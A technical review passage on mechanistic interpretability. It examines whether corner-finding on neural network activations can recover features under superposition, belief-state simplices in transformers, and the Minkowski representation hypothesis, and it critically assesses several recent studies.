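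When the directions all lie on one side of a hyperplane through the origin, their nonnegative combinations form a cone with its tip at the origin. The cone's edges, or *extreme rays*, are the directions that are not nonnegative combinations of other directions in the cone, so they serve as corners. When no such hyperplane exists and the directions span the space, their nonnegative combinations fill the whole space, which has no extreme rays. In the plane, for example, w2 + w3 gives the activation (−1, 0), which points directly away from w1.

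Corner-finding can miss most features even when all the directions lie on one side. In the plane, any number of directions can lie within a half-plane, but the wedge they form has only two edges. Hug and Schneider study n random directions in d dimensions, conditioned on all of them lying on one side. If n is more than 2d, the expected share that are extreme rays, or edges, tends to 2d/n in high dimensions, so there are about 2d edges however many features there are. With 100,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, corner-finding would miss about 98,000 of them. Dividing by v · (h − b) moves directions nearly perpendicular to v very far out, where they enclose the rest.

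A network could avoid this if every feature added the same amount per unit of its value along one shared direction. Donoho and Tanner study this case by adding a row of ones to a random W. Almost all the directions then remain extreme rays even when n is far above 2d. They also describe a constructed W that does better than a random one. In three dimensions, its directions form a cone whose cross-section is a regular polygon with n corners, so every feature's direction is an edge of the cone however large n is. The offset b can't replace the shared component, because b is the same on every input, while the shared component has to grow with the sum of the feature values.

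The features of a trained network are not random directions, so Wendel's formula is only a rough guide to them. However, the formula can hold even for very orderly directions, provided their signs are random. According to *Absorption Probabilities for Random Convex Hulls* (2026), if each of a set of fixed vectors in general position can be kept or reversed, the number of sign choices that put all of them on one side of a hyperplane does not depend on the vectors. For example, with three directions in the plane spaced 120 degrees apart, six of the eight sign choices work, which matches the formula's value of 3/4. Only the original arrangement and its complete reversal fail.

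Normalisation would be easier if the signs leaned towards a common side. *The minimum neighborliness of a random polytope* (2023) cites a theorem by Wagner and Welzl that extends Wendel's result to independent directions from lopsided distributions, where the origin is no more likely to lie inside the hull than in Wendel's case. But training in toy models has the opposite effect. The five features of Elhage and colleagues formed a regular pentagon around the origin, whereas five random directions in the plane share a half-plane with probability 5/16. *Validating Superpositions in Neural Networks* (Pfeifle, 2022) describes these toy arrangements as spherical codes, sets of points as far apart as possible on a sphere.

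The evidence from trained networks is only indirect. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) fitted 32,000 directions to the 768-dimensional activations of the vision network DINOv2. The directions overlapped more after fitting than at their random initialization, and some formed nearly opposite pairs. These estimated directions may differ from the network's own. If a network has even one pair of exactly opposite feature directions, no v has a positive inner product with both. For a nearly opposite pair, v would have to be almost perpendicular to both directions, and dividing by such small inner products would greatly amplify noise.

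### Features that vary independently

Without a valid normalisation, we can still look for the corners of the original activation cloud. Suppose that each feature in the three-direction example takes any value from 0 to 1, independently of the others. The possible feature values form a cube, whose eight corners give these activations:

| Active features, each at value 1 | Activation |
|---|---|
| none, or all three | (0, 0) |
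| 1 | w1 |
| 2 | w2 |
| 3 | w3 |
| 1 and 2 | −w3 |
| 1 and 3 | −w2 |
| 2 and 3 | −w1 |

The activations fill a regular hexagon with corners w1, w2, w3, −w1, −w2 and −w3. The corners w1, w2 and w3 are single features, and the other three are pairs of features, because w1 + w2 = −w3 and likewise for the others. If the feature directions were −w1, −w2 and −w3 instead, the activations would fill the same hexagon, but the features and the pairs would swap corners. We therefore can't tell from the hexagon's shape which three corners are the features.

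If the values are uniform between 0 and 1, no method can distinguish W from −W using activations alone, even by looking at the density of points in the hexagon. Replacing every value f_i by 1 − f_i leaves the distribution of the values unchanged and turns h into −h, so W and −W produce exactly the same distribution of activations. The symmetry disappears when features are usually zero, because most nonzero activations then lie along the true directions. Dictionary learning uses this property.

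The convex hull, however, does not record how often each activation occurs. If each feature is 1 on 5% of inputs and 0 otherwise, only about one input in 140 has exactly two active features, but these inputs produce half of the corners.

A short calculation gives the corners for any W when each feature varies independently from 0 to 1. For a vector v, the inner product with the activation is

v · (h − b) = f_1 (v · w_1) + ... + f_n (v · w_n).

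The inner product of a vector v with the activation is largest when every feature with a positive v · w_i has the value 1 and every feature with a negative one has the value 0. A set of active features is therefore a corner exactly when some v has positive inner products with the directions in the set and negative ones with all the others. A single feature is a corner only if some v has a positive inner product with that feature's direction and a negative one with every other direction.

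When five features form a regular pentagon in the plane, no direction has a positive dot product with only one of them, because every half-plane whose boundary passes through the origin contains at least two. The cloud of activations is a regular decagon, whose corners are the five sums of two neighbouring features and the five sums of three. The corners are 1.62 from the origin, while the features have length 1 and lie well inside the decagon.

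Limiting the number of active features to two does not help here. The cloud then becomes a pentagon whose corners are the five sums of neighbouring features. A corner-finding method that can handle five corners in the plane would return five evenly spaced directions, which is the right number and a plausible arrangement, but each would be 36 degrees away from the nearest feature. Separability holds in this example because every feature occurs alone on some inputs, but these pure observations aren't at the corners.

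If the feature directions are random, reversing all but one of them leaves their distribution unchanged, so the probability that a given single feature is a corner equals Wendel's probability that all the directions lie on one side of some hyperplane through the origin. With 300 features in 100 dimensions, that is about 3 in a billion. Donoho and Tanner study such clouds as projections of a cube with 2^n corners, and prove that projecting to fewer dimensions always loses some corners. In their model of random projections, the expected share that survives is also Wendel's probability, which gives six of eight corners for the hexagon. For 300 features in 100 dimensions, this tiny share still amounts to more than 10^81 corners, far too many to list.

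Features that vary independently can create false corners even without superposition. The sources (4, 0) and (0, 3), for example, had a false corner at (4, 3), their full-strength mixture. Dividing by the sum of the coordinates solved that problem. Superposition matters because it can rule out this fix.

Successive projection also does worse as more features are active together. It starts with the longest activation vector, so it tends to select the most heavily mixed inputs first. If 20 features with nearly perpendicular directions all have the value 1, and their overlaps roughly cancel, the activation has a length of about √20, or 4.5, compared with 1 when only one feature is active at that value.

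### When every sample is a corner

So far the cloud has contained every possible activation. In practice one has a finite sample, and its hull is smaller. In low dimensions, most sampled points lie inside that hull. In *Counting faces of randomly-projected polytopes when the projection radically lowers dimension*, Donoho and Tanner (2005) cite a classical result that, for N points from a Gaussian distribution in a fixed number of dimensions d, the number of corners grows only in proportion to (log N)^((d − 1)/2). But they show that when d is also large, with overwhelming probability every point is a corner and the line segment between any two points runs along the boundary of the hull.

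In a high-dimensional standard Gaussian cloud, every point is almost certainly a corner of the convex hull. A point x is a corner if x · x is larger than x · y for every other point y. For any given y, this fails with probability at most 2^(−d/2), where d is the number of dimensions. A billion points in 1,000 dimensions form about 10^18 ordered pairs, and the probability that the condition fails for any of them is below 10^(−130). Points start to fall inside the hull only when the sample is exponentially large in d.

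If the noise is spread over all d dimensions, or if each activation is the sum of so many features that the cloud is roughly Gaussian, pure and mixed inputs are both corners, so being a corner doesn't show whether an input is pure. Jin and colleagues use a projection to reduce noise, but it removes nothing in superposition because n − 1 is at least d. They also average neighbouring points, which works only if similar mixtures recur in the sample.

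Pure observations may also be missing from the sample. Suppose that a layer has 100,000 features, each active independently on one token in 5,000, so that 20 are active on average. The probability that a given feature is active and all the others are inactive is about 4 × 10^(−13), so the expected number of pure observations of that feature reaches one only after more than two trillion tokens. Real features are not independent, and the number of tokens needed could be much higher or lower, but sparse activity does not guarantee separability.

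### One feature at a time

Corner-finding can work in superposition if only one feature is active at a time. Suppose every feature reaches a maximum value of 1 and all the feature directions have length 1. After the offset is subtracted, the hull of the activations is the hull of the feature directions. Every direction is a corner of this hull, because the inner product of w_i with itself is 1 and its inner product with any other feature direction is less than 1. This holds for any number of features. For example, a thousand feature directions in the plane are the corners of a thousand-sided polygon.

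The polygon's corners are very blunt, so a little noise would hide them. Corners in high dimensions tolerate more noise. If no two directions have an inner product above 0.1, then along w_i the corner of feature i extends to 1 and no other feature extends beyond 0.1. Even with noise of length 0.4 added to every activation, no other feature would extend as far along w_i as feature i.

Features of unequal strength are harder to find. In the three-direction example with one feature active at a time, the hull is a triangle whose sides are 1/2 from the origin. If a fourth feature's largest contribution is shorter than 1/2, it lies inside the triangle whatever its direction, and corner-finding misses it. A length just above 1/2 makes it a corner if it points midway between two of the others, but it needs a length of almost 1 if it points almost along w1.

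In general, a feature is sure to be a corner if its length exceeds that of the longest feature times the largest cosine similarity between any two directions. If similarities are at most 0.1, any feature more than one tenth as strong as the strongest is sure to be a corner. The two-dimensional case therefore exaggerates the problem for weak features, although they remain the easiest to lose in noise.

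If we know the offset b, we can find weak features more simply by subtracting b, rescaling each nonzero vector to length 1 and grouping the vectors that coincide. This finds both strong and weak features, except those too weak to stand out from the noise. It also makes corner-finding largely unnecessary in the cases where corner-finding is most reliable under superposition.

It can also cope with mixtures if their feature values are nonnegative and always add up to one. The cloud of all such mixtures is a simplex with n corners, projected from n − 1 dimensions into d. Donoho and Tanner (2005) determined which parts of the simplex remain on the boundary after a random projection. Its corners survive even when there are far more of them than dimensions. Many of its *faces* survive as well: the edges, triangles and higher-dimensional parts of the boundary that mix only some of the corners. A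 typical k-dimensional face, which mixes k + 1 sources, survives if

d > 2k log(n/d),

with a small margin, when d, n and k are all large. For 100,000 sources in 1,000 dimensions this allows k up to about 100. Requiring that every k-dimensional face survive lowers the limit, eventually by a factor of e when n/d is very large.

Mathematicians call a polytope *k-neighbourly* if every set of k corners spans a face. In three dimensions, only a tetrahedron has an edge between every pair of corners, but in four or more dimensions, polytopes with any number of corners can have one. When a set of sources still spans a face, each mixture on that face has only one possible set of feature values, because no other mixture of the sources reaches the same point. By Radon's theorem, some mixtures are still ambiguous, but these involve more sources at once. This case differs from the hexagon because the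 total is fixed. In the hexagon, the same three directions produce false corners because two features can both be at full strength.

Some features do exclude one another. If the previous word is "the", it can't be any other word, and if the subject of a sentence is Alice, it isn't Bob. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2026) argues that mutual exclusivity may be a more fundamental condition for superposition than sparsity. Only features that are active together interfere, so a network should tend to place each group of mutually exclusive features in its own subspace and keep these subspaces perpendicular to one another.

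They tested this in a toy model with 12 dimensions and 40 features, split into two groups of 20. Each group had exactly one active feature on 75% of the inputs and none on the rest. After training, each group occupied five dimensions. Features overlapped within each group but were perpendicular to those in the other group. The network's output missed about 6% of the features' variance.

Within one of these subspaces only one feature is active at a time, so corner-finding could work there. It would fail in the whole activation space if each group's directions surround the origin in their subspace, because every corner of the combined cloud would then be the sum of one feature from each group rather than a single feature. Two groups of 20 features can produce 400 such corners. One would have to separate the groups before looking for corners.

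Huang and Hahn try to separate the groups of features using the activations alone. Their method rotates the activation space and divides it into perpendicular subspaces, choosing the rotation that makes each point as close as possible to its nearest neighbour within each subspace. If the groups are separated correctly, the points in a subspace lie along a few lines and have close neighbours, whereas if a subspace mixes two groups, the points spread out over all combinations of their features. In the toy models, the method recovered subspaces close to the true ones.

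Nobody knows the true groups of features in GPT-2 Small, so Huang and Hahn exchanged the contents of one subspace at a time between inputs that differed in a known respect, such as the previous word, and measured how the output changed. If one subspace holds that information, exchanging it should produce most of the effect. They scored this concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when the effect is equal across subspaces and close to 1 when a single subspace accounts for nearly all of it. Over five tests, their subspaces averaged 0.71, compared with 0.21 for a random rotation and 0.56 for subspaces built by grouping the features of a sparse autoencoder. On two of the five tests, the autoencoder baseline did better on at least one version of the score. The results support the idea that the model keeps some kinds of information in separate subspaces, but they don't establish that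 only one feature is active in each subspace at a time, which corner-finding would require.

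## Belief states: activations that do form a simplex

Corner-finding needs nonnegative coefficients with a fixed total. Probabilities over mutually exclusive possibilities meet both conditions. If a layer stored such probabilities linearly, the part of its activations that encodes them would fill a simplex without normalisation. Small networks trained on artificial sequences appear to store them this way, but the evidence is much weaker for language models processing ordinary text.

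### Probabilities over hidden states

A *hidden Markov model* (HMM) is a random process that generates a sequence of tokens. It is always in one of K hidden states. At each step it emits a token and moves to a state, possibly the same one, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. An observer sees only the tokens. The *belief state* is the list of probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the K hidden states after reading the tokens so far.

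*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a process that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. Its three states, Zero, One and Random, each have probability 1/3 before any token arrives. Suppose the first token is 0. Zero always emits a 0 and moves to One, which contributes 1/3 to the probability of One. Random emits a 0 half the time and moves to Zero, which contributes 1/6 to the probability of Zero. One never emits a 0, so it contributes nothing. Dividing by the total of 1/2 gives a probability of 2/3 for One and 1/3 for Zero.

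In general, if the row vector η is the current belief and T^(x) is the matrix whose entry (i, j) is the probability that a process in state i emits token x and moves to state j, the new belief is

η′ = ηT^(x) / (sum of the entries of ηT^(x)).

| Tokens so far | Zero | One | Random | Probability that the next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
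| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

A belief over three states is a point in a triangle, and a belief over K states is a point in a simplex with K vertices. This is because the hidden states exclude one another, as the research organisation Simplex (2025) explains in a progress report. Each vertex represents certainty about one state, and uncertain beliefs lie between the vertices. In the table, the belief after the tokens 0 and 1 is at the vertex for Random.

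If a layer stores the belief linearly, its activation contains the sum p_1 w_1 + ... + p_K w_K, where p_i is the probability of state i and w_i is the vector for that state. The probabilities add up to 1, so one can rise only if another falls, whereas an ordinary feature such as "mentions a dog" can grow while the others stay the same. Each vertex of the simplex is the point the sum reaches when one state is certain. A vertex is not a direction in which the activation can grow without limit, because a point beyond it would require a probability above 1.

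Only the differences between vertices, such as w_2 − w_1, have definite directions. These differences span K − 1 dimensions if the vertices are affinely independent. The individual vectors w_i are not uniquely determined. Since the probabilities sum to one, adding the same vector to every w_i and subtracting it from the offset b leaves the activation unchanged. For ordinary features, the rule that inactive features have the value zero fixes b, but here the probabilities can never all be zero.

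### Triangles in small transformers

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next token of such processes. Their main example, Mess3, has three states and three tokens. Each state tends to persist and to emit its own token. In a transformer, every layer adds its output to a running total called the *residual stream*, which had 64 dimensions in this network. For every possible input, the researchers calculated the correct belief state, then used linear regression to find the plane in the residual stream that best matched these belief states.

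The beliefs of an ideal observer of Mess3 form a fractal inside the triangle. The same fractal appeared in the plane, including when the regression was fitted on 20% of the inputs and tested on the rest. Shuffling the beliefs among the inputs made the fitted points collapse to the centre of the triangle, so the fractal was not simply an artefact of fitting a regression to high-dimensional data. The fit also improved during training.

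The regression used the correct beliefs as labels, so this was not corner-finding. Corner-finding might still have come close to recovering the pure states, because some inputs are nearly pure. With the usual settings for this process, in which a state persists with probability 0.9 and emits its own token with probability 0.85, the belief in any one state is at most about 0.989. If each state emitted its own token only half the time, the limit would be about 0.90, and a method that selects data points as corners would return mixtures with about 10% of their weight on the other states.

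In Mess3, the next-token probabilities are an invertible linear function of the belief, so a network that stored only its predictions would contain the same triangle. The other process Shai and colleagues studied emits two random bits and then a third bit that depends on both. It has 36 distinct belief states, many of which imply the same next-token probabilities, so storing the beliefs differs from storing only the predictions. The predicted arrangement appeared in the residual streams of all layers taken together, but not in any single layer. Distances between the belief states accounted for 95% of the variance in the distances between their representations, while distances between next-token probabilities accounted for 31%. The network therefore kept information that it would need only for later tokens.

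Even so, a regression can recover a belief along directions the network doesn't use. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, tested the same Mess3 network by moving activations within the fitted plane and comparing the output with the prediction that the new belief implies. The plane from ordinary regression predicted beliefs almost perfectly, but moving activations within it barely changed the output. A regression with a penalty on large weights found a belief triangle in a different plane, which the network does use. Interventions in this plane worked, and the squared error of the output fell from 0.21 to 0.002. The plane was within 29 degrees of one fitted directly to the effects of interventions, while the ordinary regression's plane was almost perpendicular to that one.

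A good fit can also occur without training. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained two-layer transformers on processes with four hidden states, and a linear regression on their activations explained 78% to 93% of the variance in the beliefs. Regressions on an untrained transformer's activations, or on just the last four tokens, did about equally well. In these processes the recent tokens largely determine the belief, and an untrained transformer carries them forward.

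Shai and colleagues used processes with three to five states. They expect natural language to need more states than the residual stream has dimensions. If so, a network could store the beliefs only in compressed form, the vertices would no longer be affinely independent, and superposition would return.

### Searching a language model for simplices

Nobody knows the hidden states behind ordinary text, so there are no correct beliefs to fit a regression to. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, instead searched for simplices in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, an open language model from Google. He started from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) rather than looking for corners in the raw activations. An SAE is a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. This one had 16,384 *latents*, each with its own direction, and about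 68 were active on a typical token.

Levinson grouped the latents into clusters, once with 512 clusters and once with 768, so that the directions in each cluster lay close to a common low-dimensional subspace. For each candidate cluster, he added up the contributions of its latents on every token where at least one was active, and discarded the rest of the activation. He fitted a simplex to these sums with AANet, a neural form of archetypal analysis that also allows curved shapes. AANet describes each sum by its *mixture coordinates*, one per corner, which are nonnegative and add up to one.

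He tried two to seven corners for each cluster and kept the cluster if adding corners brought little improvement beyond some number, which had to be at least three. Two corners would give only a line segment, which an ordinary feature also produces. This left 13 clusters, eleven with three corners and two with four, each containing 4 to 26 latents. For comparison, he assigned latents to clusters at random and applied the same geometric screening. Three of these random clusters, which he calls null clusters, passed.

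Levinson first checked the procedure on a small transformer trained on five independent processes at once. Each of its 432 tokens combined one symbol from every process. Without using labels, his clustering produced a separate cluster for each process, and these clusters predicted the beliefs with an average R² (share of variance explained) of 0.61, ranging from 0.31 to 0.89. These figures come from the best of many settings, and they measure how well a cluster predicts a belief, not whether the fitted corners coincide with hidden states. In two of the five processes, the beliefs do not form a simplex. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) did use labels, for two interacting processes, and recovered both beliefs from one transformer by linear regression with an R² of at least 0.992.

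### The tiling artifact

Archetypal analysis returns corners for any data, so a good fit is only weak evidence that the model represents a belief state. Levinson worries most about what he calls a *tiling artifact*, in which several latents respond to different regions of some property of the text. Their directions can span a triangle even if the model never stores a mixture of three states.

He tested whether the mixture coordinates carry information that is not in any single latent. If they do, they should predict the model's next-token probabilities better than the best latent does. For each cluster, he chose the 50 tokens whose log-probabilities varied most and used linear regression to predict each token's log-probability, once from all the coordinates and once from each latent separately. He scored the predictions on held-out samples and counted the tokens for which the coordinates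 did better. He ran the test on samples near the corners and again on samples from the interior, where a real mixture should matter most.

Five of the 13 clusters had a significant advantage in at least one of the two tests. The table lists them with the null clusters. The first number in each cluster's name is the number of clusters in the run.

| Cluster | Latents | Coordinates win near corners | Coordinates win in interior | Steering score |
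|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512_181 | 26 | 100% | 100% | not tested |
| 512_229 | 22 | 100% | 58% | not tested |
| 512_471 | 10 | 0% | 84% | not tested |
| 512_504 | 22 | 0% | 100% | not tested |
| 768_596 | 6 | 98% | 16% | 0.419 |
| 512_138 (null) | 51 | 0% | 0% | 0.358 |
| 512_345 (null) | 47 | 6% | 0% | 0.150 |
| 768_310 (null) | 17 | 22% | 0% | 0.272 |

The caption of Levinson's results table says that one null cluster passes the interior test, but the table gives all three a win rate of zero and a p-value of 1.00. The abstract and main text also report that no null cluster passes either test, so the caption is probably left over from an earlier version. An appendix gives slightly different near-corner figures for two of the null clusters, 2% and 16%, which would not change the outcome.

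The contrast of five passes to none, which Levinson regards as his central result, could easily be chance because there are only three null clusters. Five passes scattered at random over the 16 clusters would miss all three null clusters about 29% of the time. Two of the null clusters also have far more latents than any of the real candidates, so they are not a close match. The very small p-values, some below 10^(−15), are weaker evidence than they look. The test gives a value that small whenever all 50 tokens agree, and it treats the tokens as independent, although their probabilities come from the same samples and must add up to one.

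The test also doesn't exclude tiling. Suppose there are three equally common contexts, each activating a different latent with no mixtures, and a token's log-probability is −1, −2 and −3 in these contexts. The best single latent explains 75% of the variance because it only separates one context from the other two, while the coordinates separate all three and explain 100%. Two ordinary features that both affect the same token would give the coordinates a similar advantage. Passing the test shows that no single latent contains all the information, but a belief is only one possible reason. A harder test would compare the coordinates with all the cluster's latents together.

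The coordinates outperformed the best latent by moderate margins. Near the corners of cluster 512_181, the coordinates explained 61% of the variance and the best latent explained 54%. In the interior, the coordinates explained 24% and the best latent 16%. This cluster has the most consistent predictive advantage, but its corners are hard to interpret. Levinson notes that 26 latents may simply combine several distinctions in the text.

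### Steering towards a corner

Levinson also tried to change the model's output by moving the activation towards a chosen corner. A language model first described each corner from examples, and another judged whether the continuation after the intervention fitted the target corner's description. The steering score is the share of continuations that fitted, for the best combination of intervention strength and duration. Five of the 13 clusters did not qualify because their corner descriptions were too unreliable.

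Of the eight clusters that qualified, 768_596 had the highest score, 0.419. The other seven scored between 0.118 and 0.356, all below the best null cluster's 0.358. Levinson emphasises that 768_596 is the only cluster that succeeded in both prediction and steering. No other cluster could have done so, because the other four that passed the prediction test did not qualify for steering.

The descriptions of its three corners suggest that they correspond to the grammatical first, second and third person. The second-person corner accounts for about 78% of the samples near corners, but the judging model could rarely identify it even in unsteered text. Levinson calls it a *phantom vertex* and suspects that it represents a common default state. Steering worked best between the first- and third-person corners.

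At each corner, a single latent supplies at least 97% of the cluster's total activation. Automatic descriptions of these three latents mention programming, charitable donations and conversational phrases. Tiling would produce this pattern. In the interior, where a belief should be a real mixture, the coordinates explained none of the variance on average, while the best latent explained 9%. Levinson calls his findings preliminary and notes that confirming a belief in ordinary text would require data with reliably labeled hidden states.

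### Supplying the hidden states

In two newer studies, the researchers chose the hidden process, which avoids the problem of missing labels. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open language models long strings of letters generated by 40 HMMs. The models had not been trained on these processes, but they learned to predict the letters well over the first several thousand tokens. Linear regression on the activations recovered the belief states with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99 at the best layer, far above the results for shuffled beliefs. For two of the four families of processes, the activations predicted the beliefs better than the true next-token probabilities did.

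They also replaced the belief in the activations with a different one, using a fitted map from beliefs to activations, the reverse of the regression that failed for Emneby and colleagues. In later layers, this moved the models' predictions towards those that the new belief implied, while inserting an unrelated belief had no such effect. A large pretrained model can therefore form and use something close to a belief simplex while it reads. Balcells and colleagues acknowledge that the change in the next prediction might come only from the part of the belief that determines next-token probabilities. Strings of two or three letters are also very different from ordinary text.

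Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, hid a variable with eight states in text that was closer to ordinary text. He generated it with Gemma-2-2B, adding one of eight unrelated SAE directions to the model's activations at each token. The active direction changed every 20 tokens on average, always to one of its two neighbours on a ring. He then trained a new transformer on about 100 million tokens of this text. Because he knew the ring's transition probabilities and could compute Gemma's token probabilities in each state, he could calculate an ideal observer's belief about the current state.

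Linear regression on the new transformer's activations explained 49% of the variance of this belief. The regression's most probable state was the true one on 58% of tokens, compared with 76% for the ideal observer. Much of the explained variance did not depend on learning the ring. Regression on the activations of a transformer trained on a control text, in which the variable jumped to any of the other seven states with equal probability, still reached an R² of 0.41 on the original text. The two transformers did equally well before the variable's first change in a document, when information about the ring does not help even the ideal observer. This supports Jerpelea's view that the extra 0.08 in R² reflects learning how the states follow one another.

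The states themselves can also have an arrangement, apart from the beliefs about them. Jerpelea averaged the activations for each state, using only tokens before the first change so that traces of a previous state could not create a ring. The eight averages lay partly on a circle in the correct order. The circle explained 38% of the variance among them, more than for any of the other 2,519 possible orders. For the eight vertices of a regular simplex, it would explain 29% in every order. Most of the variance is therefore outside the circle, but neighbouring states are somewhat closer together than they would be in a regular simplex. Jerpelea did not test whether changing the belief or the position on the ring affects the transformer's output.

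## Activation shapes with the wrong corners or none

Activations that encode a belief about one hidden variable fill a simplex whose corners are the states one wants to find. But a layer usually has to represent several variables at once, and the activations can then fill a shape whose corners each combine several states. Some variables, such as the time of day, also have no natural list of states, so the shape may have no finite list of corners.

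### Sums of polytopes

Suppose a layer stores the grammatical person and number of a sentence's subject. Person has the states first (1, 0, 0), second (−1/2, 0.866, 0) and third (−1/2, −0.866, 0). Number has the states singular (0, 0, −1) and plural (0, 0, 1). The layer adds one vector for person and one for number, and uses a weighted average of the states where the text leaves the matter open. The possible activations are then all the sums of one point from a triangle and one point from a line segment. Mathematicians call this set the *Minkowski sum* of the two shapes. Here it is a prism with six corners:

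| | First person | Second person | Third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | (1, 0, −1) | (−1/2, 0.866, −1) | (−1/2, −0.866, −1) |
| Plural | (1, 0, 1) | (−1/2, 0.866, 1) | (−1/2, −0.866, 1) |

The prism has six corners but there are only five states, and each corner is a pair of states. "Plural" on its own, (0, 0, 1), is the centre of the top triangle. Successive projection finds only three of the six corners. All six are equally long, so its first selection depends on noise. It next selects the corner with the same person and the other number, then a corner with a different person. These three corners span all three dimensions, so it can't find any more. Archetypal analysis with five archetypes, the true number of states, cannot fit the data exactly, because no five points in the prism have all six corners in their convex hull. The gap between the number of states and the number of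 corners grows quickly with the number of variables. For example, ten variables with three states each have 30 states and up to 59,049 corners.

The edges of the prism are more informative than its corners, because each edge changes only one variable. For every person, subtracting the singular corner from the plural corner gives (0, 0, 2). Edges also change only one variable in a sum of any polytopes (convex hulls of finitely many points), provided no two of them have parallel edges. This property is hard to use in practice, because in a high-dimensional sample the segment between almost any two points can run along the boundary.

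Attention layers in transformers produce sums of this kind. Each *attention head* in a layer computes a *value vector* for every input token and outputs a weighted average of these vectors, so its output lies in their convex hull. A linear map then moves the corners of this hull without changing the weights, and the layer adds the results from all its heads.

Fel and colleagues use this derivation as part of their case for the *Minkowski representation hypothesis*, which says that a layer has a large set of archetypes, divided into groups. Each activation is a sum of weighted averages of archetypes, one from each of a few groups. For example, the activation for an image patch might combine "rabbit" from a group of animals, "brown" from a group of colours and "fluffy" from a group of textures. Under this hypothesis, a concept is a point or a region instead of a direction, and pushing an activation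 past the point for "rabbit" takes it outside the range that the network normally produces.

The derivation doesn't prove the full hypothesis. A head computes its value vectors from the current image, so each image has its own polytopes, whereas the hypothesis requires the same archetypes to recur across images. Fel and colleagues also prove that the outputs fill the whole Minkowski sum if every head can produce every set of weights. The version of DINOv2 they study doesn't meet this condition because each head has 261 tokens to weight, but its query, the vector from which it computes the weights, has only 64 dimensions. For this model, the proof guarantees only that the outputs lie within the sum.

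Knowing the exact shape of the sum might not be enough to recover its parts. Fel and colleagues state as a proposition that the decomposition is generally not unique, but their worked example only cuts one side of a rectangle into two shorter parallel segments, which splits one feature into two with the same direction. Their general proof also has a gap. It describes each shape by how far it extends in every direction and subtracts one such description from another, but the result may not describe any shape. A triangle, for instance, can only be split into smaller copies of itself, and the prism only into smaller copies of its triangle and its segment.

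The problem does occur with the hexagon in the three-direction example. The hexagon is the sum of three segments from the origin to w1, w2 and w3, but it is also the sum of two triangles, one with corners 0, w1 and −w3 and the other with corners 0, −w1 and w3. It could therefore come from three yes-or-no features or from two variables with three states each. Fel and colleagues suggest looking at attention weights and earlier layers, where the parts may still be separate.

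They offer three pieces of evidence from the last layer of DINOv2. In the first test, they moved in a straight line from one token's activation to another's and found that the line soon left the neighbourhood of the data. Paths that hopped between neighbouring data points stayed close, which is nearly inevitable because such a path visits a data point at every hop. A single Minkowski sum would not predict the straight-line result, since a sum of convex sets is convex and contains every straight line between its points. The lines could have left the neighbourhood of the data because different tokens use different groups of archetypes, or because data points are far apart in 768 dimensions.

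The second test used archetypal analysis to reconstruct the tokens of one image at a time. About ten archetypes per image did as well as the sparse autoencoder with 32,000 directions. (Fel and colleagues describe the archetypes' error as similar in one place and lower in another.) But the archetypes were fitted separately to the 261 tokens of each image, while the autoencoder used one dictionary for all images and at most about eight directions per token. Ten points span at most nine dimensions, so the first nine principal components of the same image would fit at least as well. The result shows that the tokens of an image lie close to a low-dimensional flat surface, which many other hypotheses also allow.

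In the third test, clustering the archetypes by how often they occurred together revealed blocks, as the hypothesis predicts. But clustering puts archetypes that co-occur side by side, so correlated weights of almost any origin would produce some blocks. Fel and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and specific to this model. DINOv2 is also a favourable case for the hypothesis, because its training compares tokens with 128,000 learned prototypes and converts the scores into weights that add up to one.

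### Beliefs about several variables

Better evidence for sums comes from small networks whose correct beliefs the researchers could calculate. For two yes-or-no variables, a full belief assigns a probability to each of the four combinations, and such beliefs fill a tetrahedron. A network could instead store only the probability that each variable is true. These pairs of probabilities fill a square, the Minkowski sum of two segments.

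If the variables are independent given the tokens so far, the square loses no information, because the four joint probabilities are products such as pq and p(1 − q). Otherwise it can lose a lot. For example, if the variables are certain to be equal and both values are equally likely, the network stores (1/2, 1/2), the same point it would store if the variables were independent and each equally likely to take either value.

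Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested whether a transformer learns one joint belief about all the combinations or a separate belief about each process. As in Levinson's test on a small transformer, each training token merged the outputs of five independent processes, with nothing to mark the parts. Each process has a three-dimensional belief vector that varies in two dimensions, so five separate beliefs vary in ten dimensions, while a joint belief would vary in 3^5 − 1 = 242. After training, 11 dimensions held 95% of the variance of the activations, whereas the joint belief would have needed 135. Networks with 480 dimensions, enough for the full joint belief, gave similar results.

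To find where each belief was stored, the researchers varied the output of one process at a time while keeping the other four fixed. The dimensions of the five resulting subspaces added up to 14, and the subspaces together spanned 12 dimensions, so they were nearly perpendicular.

The networks also tended to represent beliefs separately when this was inaccurate. In another experiment, the researchers replaced some tokens with random ones. Because an observer can't tell which tokens are random, the beliefs about the five processes depend on one another. The networks still settled into about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. When the noise was strong, they later expanded into more dimensions and made better predictions.

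*Beliefs in feedback* extends the result to processes that influence each other. In its experiments, replacing the belief about one process in a transformer's activations while leaving the other belief unchanged moved the network's output about 98% of the way to the prediction implied by the new pair of beliefs, though the method did not work for every process tested. The paper also proves that any sequence of paired observations could have come from two interacting agents, so successfully describing data in terms of two agents does not show that the data came from two parts.

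A vertex method could find single states only within the subspace of one process, as with groups of mutually exclusive features. Shai and colleagues located these subspaces by controlling each process separately, which nobody can do for ordinary text. They note that finding the subspaces without such control will require new tools. Huang and Hahn try to do this by searching for perpendicular subspaces.

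### Rounded sets

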